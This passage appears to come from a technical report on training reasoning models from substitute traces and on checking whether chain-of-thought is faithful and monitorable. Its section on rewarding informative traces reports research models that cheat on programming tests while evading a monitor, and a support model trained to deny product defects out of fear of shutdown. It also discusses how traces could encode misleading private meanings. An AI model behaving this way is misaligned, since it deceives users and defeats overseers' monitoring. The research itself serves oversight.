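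Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) had such a record, which let them run a useful test in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-8B on a DeepSeek model's traces for medical exam questions. The teacher first worked without the answer key. Where it produced too few correct traces, they showed it the right option and asked it to reason towards that. These hinted traces made up 870 of the dataset's 20,356 traces (4.3 percent).

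The student chose the right option more often after training, but its reasoning contained more false statements. A language-model judge found an error in 50.3 percent of its steps, up from 30.6 percent. Two clinical experts, who labelled 450 steps without knowing which model wrote them, found a rise of about 13 points. Jiang and colleagues then retrained the student without the hinted traces, which made up 4.3 percent of the data. On 500 questions, this reduced the average rise in the error rate by about a quarter, from 16.0 to 11.8 points. However, the hinted traces came from questions the teacher found hard, so removing them also changed the mix of questions.

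This test requires a dataset with a record of what the trace writer saw. If a developer buys traces or downloads them from a public collection, the safest entry in that record is "unknown".

### Cutting traces short

If the record is missing or doubtful, a developer can apply the truncation test described earlier to the training traces. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) develops this into a test called TRACE, designed to catch models that exploit a loophole without mentioning it. TRACE measures how often the forced answer at each cut earns the reward, and plots this against how much of the trace was kept. A model that uses a loophole can usually earn the reward after very little of its trace, so the area under its curve is large. TRACE flags a response if its area exceeds the model's average before reinforcement learning.

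In their audit of AI tutors, Shen and colleagues found that this test can give a badly misleading result. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct explained 1,000 grade-school word problems under three conditions. It saw only the question, or also a private note with the correct answer, or a note with a wrong answer one higher than the correct one. With a note, the prompt told it to write as if it were deriving the answer. The researchers cut each explanation after 10, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent and asked for the answer. They tested the explanations written with the correct note twice, once with the note still in the prompt and once without it. The table gives the share of correct answers, in percent:

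| Writer saw | Prompt during the test | No explanation | First 10% | Whole explanation | Median area |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question only | question only | 11.6 | 11.3 | 78.4 | 0.375 |
| Question and answer | question and answer | 99.8 | 99.7 | 91.9 | 0.900 |
| Question and answer | question only | 11.6 | 12.6 | 89.6 | 0.375 |

The explanations appeared to reveal the answer immediately when the prompt included the note, but without the note they revealed it no earlier than explanations written from the question alone. A developer should run the test with the prompt that the student will see, and include a cut at 0 percent as a baseline.

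The explanations in the last row had a normal curve even though their writer had seen the answer, so a normal curve doesn't prove that the writer worked without it. The notes clearly influenced what the model wrote. Wrong notes lowered its accuracy from 78.2 to 61.3 percent, and 272 of its 387 incorrect responses ended in exactly the number from the note. The audit used one small model and easy problems, but it is a good reason to keep records even if every trace passes the truncation test.

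The early signal can be much stronger on harder problems. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* used a simpler check, searching for the correct answer in the first 20 percent of each trace. Qwen3-8B wrote two traces for each of 935 mathematics problems, one in which it saw the answer and had to reason towards it, and one in which it did not see the answer. The answer appeared early in 47.4 percent of the traces written with the answer and 26.6 percent of those written without it.

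#### A worked example

Take two invented traces of about 200 words for the jacket problem, in which a jacket costs 80 dollars after a 20 percent discount. The forward trace begins by adding the discount back, gets 96, finds that this doesn't fit and eventually divides 80 by 0.8. The backward trace says in its opening sentence that the price must have been 100 and then confirms it. A student model sees the question and the first part of a trace, and has to answer at once, without further reasoning. Suppose it does so 50 times per cut, with these shares of correct answers:

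| Trace | 0% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forward | 30 | 10 | 46 | 100 |
| Backward | 30 | 94 | 96 | 100 |

The forward trace at first lowers the student's share of correct answers, because its opening leads to the wrong answer, 96. The share then rises as the trace corrects the mistake and reaches the right method. With the backward trace, the share jumps from 30 to 94 percent within 20 words, and the other 180 words barely change it. A student trained on many such traces practices stating a result and then defending it. With 50 attempts, each share has a margin of error of up to 14 points, so the 64-point jump is clear, but a 10-point jump could be chance.

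An early jump can also have a harmless cause. If the student already answers 90 percent correctly before seeing any of the trace, the question is easy or the student remembers it, so that accuracy doesn't come from the trace. A solver may also make a good estimate in its second sentence and spend the rest of the trace checking it. In the experiment with 935 problems, whether the answer appeared early seemed to depend partly on the problem. When it appeared early in the answer-conditioned trace, it also appeared early in the blind trace for the same problem 48.9 percent of the time, compared with 6.0 percent for the other problems. The best comparison is therefore a blind trace by the same writer for the same question.

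The test's result also depends on the model used to run it. *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a way to train models to give their usual answer after reading only part of a trace. Such a model would produce early jumps even with good traces.

### Counting doubt and backtracking

Another check compares how often the traces express doubt or backtrack with how often forward-written traces do. The counts should be per token, as in the comparison by Kim and colleagues, and both sets of traces should cover similar problems, since harder ones tend to produce more doubt.

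A very low rate of hedging is a useful warning, but a normal rate is weak evidence that a trace is sound. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, including a finished write-up in the prompt barely lowered the rate, so counting hedges would miss that kind of answer-conditioned trace. In Jiang and colleagues' medical experiment, the student's hedging rate barely changed, from 0.40 to 0.42, while its factual errors increased sharply.

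Trace length can also be misleading. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) found that supervised training increased a model's average trace from 7,148 to 8,361 tokens but lowered its backtracking frequency from 24.2 to 14.4. The model apparently produced the extra text by imitating the wordiness of its training examples. Reinforcement learning left overall backtracking about the same but shifted it towards problems the model could solve. Developers should therefore count backtracking separately in correct and incorrect attempts.

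None of these checks verifies that a step is true. In subjects such as medicine, someone who knows the subject has to read a sample of the traces.

### Repairing answer-conditioned traces

If a pipeline has to show the writer the answer, the wording of the request makes a large difference. The 16.2-point loss on MATH500 described earlier came from showing the answer and also asking for reasoning that arrives at it. The same paper varied the request while keeping the answer visible:

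| How the writer worked | Student's MATH500 accuracy, % |
| --- | --- |
| Answer visible, reason towards it | 78.9 |
| Answer visible, derive first and state it at the end | 90.7 |
| Answer visible, two more neutral requests | 93.7 and 94.3 |
| Answer hidden | 95.1 |

Seeing the answer lowered scores by only about one point under the neutral requests, which fits the small effect of answer visibility in some of the experiments described earlier. Most of the harm came from the instruction to justify the answer, so the prompt is an important part of the record.

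A developer who already has the traces can drop or trim the worst ones. Students trained on the 438 traces that named the answer early averaged 67 percent accuracy over three runs, and students trained on the other 497 averaged 85 percent. Removing only the line where each early trace first gave the answer, about 1.4 percent of its text, raised accuracy from 64.2 to 88.8 percent in a single run. This repair is easy, but training on traces written for the same problems without seeing the answer gave 94.0 percent.

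The text search can also help predict problems before training. Across eight reasoning models, each trained on its own traces, the more answer-conditioning increased early answers, the more accuracy the model lost (a correlation of 0.96). For a model from a new family, the predicted loss was 17.4 points and the actual loss was 17.6. Only eight models were tested, all in the same set-up, so the search is better for ranking possible writers than for forecasting an exact loss.

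### Checking the student

The same search can be run on the student's own responses. Qwen3-8B named its answer early in 48.7 percent of responses after training on answer-conditioned traces, compared with 36.5 percent after training on blind ones. On problems that both students and the original model solved, the gap was still 9.4 points. This is direct evidence that students copy the habit. However, responses were also longer after answer-conditioned training, and measuring earliness in absolute characters narrows the 9.4-point gap to between 2 and 4 points.

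A student model can pass a truncation test and still reason inaccurately. Jiang and colleagues' medical student model settled on its answer later than the original model, and its answer probabilities changed more during the trace, so the trace did influence the answer. But many more of its reasoning steps were false than in the original model's traces. A developer who plans to show, monitor or reuse the traces needs to test both whether they influence the answer and whether their steps are true.

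### Rewarding informative traces

If a student fails these tests, further training may help. *Monitorability Is Trainable* describes a method by Anwar, Bakker and colleagues that rewards a trace for being informative about the model's own output. The method needs no labels for good or bad behaviour. It also needs no monitor, so the student can't learn to fool a particular one.

For each prompt x, the model samples n traces z₁ … zₙ with outputs y₁ … yₙ. The reward for trace i is

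rᵢ = (1/Tᵢ) [log p(yᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) Σₖ p(yᵢ | x, zₖ))]

where Tᵢ is the number of tokens in the output. The reward is high if the output is much more likely after its own trace than after the average trace for the same prompt. Suppose that there are four traces and a one-token output, with probability 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2 after each of the others. The average is 0.35, and the reward is log(0.8 / 0.35) = 0.83. If the output has probability 0.8 after all four traces, the reward is zero. Averaged over many samples, the reward estimates the mutual information between trace and output, given the prompt.

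The training also limits the rewards for the most informative quarter of traces, so improvement has to come from the others. It penalises the model for changing which output follows a given trace, because the model could otherwise raise its reward by giving ordinary phrases private meanings.

#### Three degraded models

The researchers tested the method on models whose traces earlier training had made less useful.

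One model, GPT-OSS-120B, had been trained to solve science questions with short traces. A judge rated how complete and readable its traces were from 0 to 4. The average had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48, and the method recovered 56 percent of that loss while keeping 80 percent of the token savings. On mathematics contest problems, it recovered only 24 percent. Simply rewarding longer traces worked about as well for this model.

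Another was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained to pass visible programming tests while evading a monitor. It usually cheated by writing code that passed those tests and failed hidden ones. The results, in percent, were as follows:

| Further training | Programs that cheat | Correct programs | Cheats caught | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 86.3 | 11.2 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Full method | 26.6 | 48.6 | 37.4 | 3.9 |
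| Reward for length only | 64.4 | 26.5 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| Without the penalty on changed outputs | 10.7 | 20.7 | 54.5 | 20.1 |

The g-mean² score from the previous section rises from 0.01 to 0.36 with the full method, but the monitor still misses almost two thirds of the remaining cheats.

The last was a customer-support version of GPT-OSS-120B. It had been trained on invented documents that taught it to conceal product defects and warned of a monitor that would have it shut down. Before the new training, it explicitly denied a defect in 55.6 percent of relevant cases, and the monitor caught 39.5 percent of the denials. Afterward, it denied defects in 24.5 percent of cases, and the monitor caught 93.1 percent of the denials.

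The method also worked on the 7B distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, which nobody had deliberately degraded. A monitor read part of the model's trace on requests from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and predicted whether the response would be safe. The monitor's accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe responses, rose from 63.8 to 74.6 percent. No one has tried the method on a student trained on substitute traces.

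#### What the method costs

The method scores every output under every trace for the same prompt, so eight samples need 64 scores. This takes a lot of compute with larger groups or long agentic tasks. Traces can also get longer, as in the programming experiment, where their average length rose from 53 tokens to 237.

The penalty on changed outputs is essential. Without it, the compressed model answered 27.4 percent of the science questions correctly, compared with 46.6 percent with it, and its traces were nearly four times as long and no easier to monitor. With the penalty, accuracy mostly held steady or improved. The method did not clearly change how well the compressed model could control its traces on request, and it is unknown whether the gains would persist after more training or under a deliberate attempt to evade a monitor.

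### Informative traces and faithful ones

A trace can be highly informative about an output without explaining what caused it. If a model wrote "I will cheat" before every honest program and "I will solve this properly" before every dishonest one, its traces would predict its behaviour perfectly but be false. The penalty discourages the model from developing such a code during this training, but it also preserves any misleading code the model already has. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) showed earlier that a trace must carry some information about the output to be monitorable, but that this is not sufficient.

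A well-written justification would probably score highly too. The researchers took 50 science questions and replaced the trained model's reasoning with other text, keeping its outputs the same. Its real reasoning scored 100.1 on their scale, the answer alone scored 102.7, and the reasoning followed by the answer scored 105.1. Unrelated reasoning followed by the right answer scored −105.9, so the surrounding text also has to fit. A justification fits the question and names the answer, which is all this reward measures. The researchers did not test justifications directly, but the formula does not distinguish them from derivations.

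The reward also does little to train a model to disclose a hint. Suppose the prompt says that a professor favours option B, and all the sampled responses choose B. Every trace then predicts the output about equally well, so the reward is near zero whether or not the trace mentions the professor. If only some responses choose B, a trace can earn the reward by arguing for B, and also mentioning the professor adds almost nothing.

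Even so, the training made some traces more faithful in practice. In the programming experiment, a judge found that the program matched the plan in the trace 78.6 percent of the time, up from 6.8 percent. Cutting the trace short also changed the outcome much more than before. When the researchers gave the new traces to the degraded model, it wrote correct programs 47.6 percent of the time, compared with 12.0 percent with its own traces. The new traces therefore caused most of the improvement.

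On the sets of harmful requests, by contrast, the effect of truncating traces did not increase, although monitors predicted the responses better. If a student has learned to justify its answers, the method might make the justifications match the answers more closely without changing the habit of justifying them. The truncation test would be a way to check whether this happens.

### Alternatives to substitute traces

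A developer can also avoid substitutes. The main alternatives solve different problems:

| Alternative | Main cost | What it fixes | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traces from an open teacher | access to the hidden teacher's extra ability | no gap between native trace and training text | the teacher's own omissions |
| The student's own correct traces | many attempts on hard problems | no visible answer and no unfamiliar style | lucky guesses and the student's existing habits |
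| Reinforcement learning without a warm start | computing power, and problems the model can sometimes solve | no borrowed reasoning to imitate | traces that reach answers without explaining them |

Open teachers are the simplest choice. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) names several ready-made collections of machine-written traces, including s1K and OpenThoughts. A developer can inspect the full traces and experiment on the teacher itself. But an open teacher may have little to offer a strong student. Blind traces from two open 8B and 9B models left Qwen3-8B at 94.0 and 93.0 percent on MATH500, slightly below its original 95.2. Answer-conditioned traces from the same teachers lowered its score to 79.2 and 82.8, so using an open teacher avoids a large drop only if the teacher writes its traces without seeing the answer.

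Sampling from the student takes more compute on problems it rarely solves, and the results vary. When the eight models mentioned above trained on their own blind traces, three became more accurate and five became less accurate. The changes ranged from a gain of 10.1 points for the 7B distilled R1 to a loss of 12.0 points for the 8B version based on Llama. Most of these results come from single runs. Qwen3-8B scored 95.2 percent when trained on blind traces alone, but 91.2 percent when answer-conditioned traces were added for the problems it had failed, as in STaR.

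Reinforcement learning without a warm start can produce reasoning habits that no one demonstrated. When Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode off, its responses quickly became longer and expressed more doubt as its training score rose. OpenAI argues that such training in effect searches for the traces that best help the model reach a rewarded answer. The experiments with maze models trained on swapped traces showed that a helpful trace need not be readable or truthful. Skipping the warm start also gives up its benefits, which mattered for the small Llama student in Javaheri and colleagues' experiments but not for the Qwen students.

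Developers can also combine these methods by applying reinforcement learning to one open model and distilling its full traces into others. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives theoretical support for this. In its simplified model of reasoning as a search, reinforcement learning teaches efficient backtracking, and supervised training on the resulting traces transfers that skill to a student. The developer then runs the expensive reinforcement learning only once, and every student can learn from traces whose origin the developer knows.
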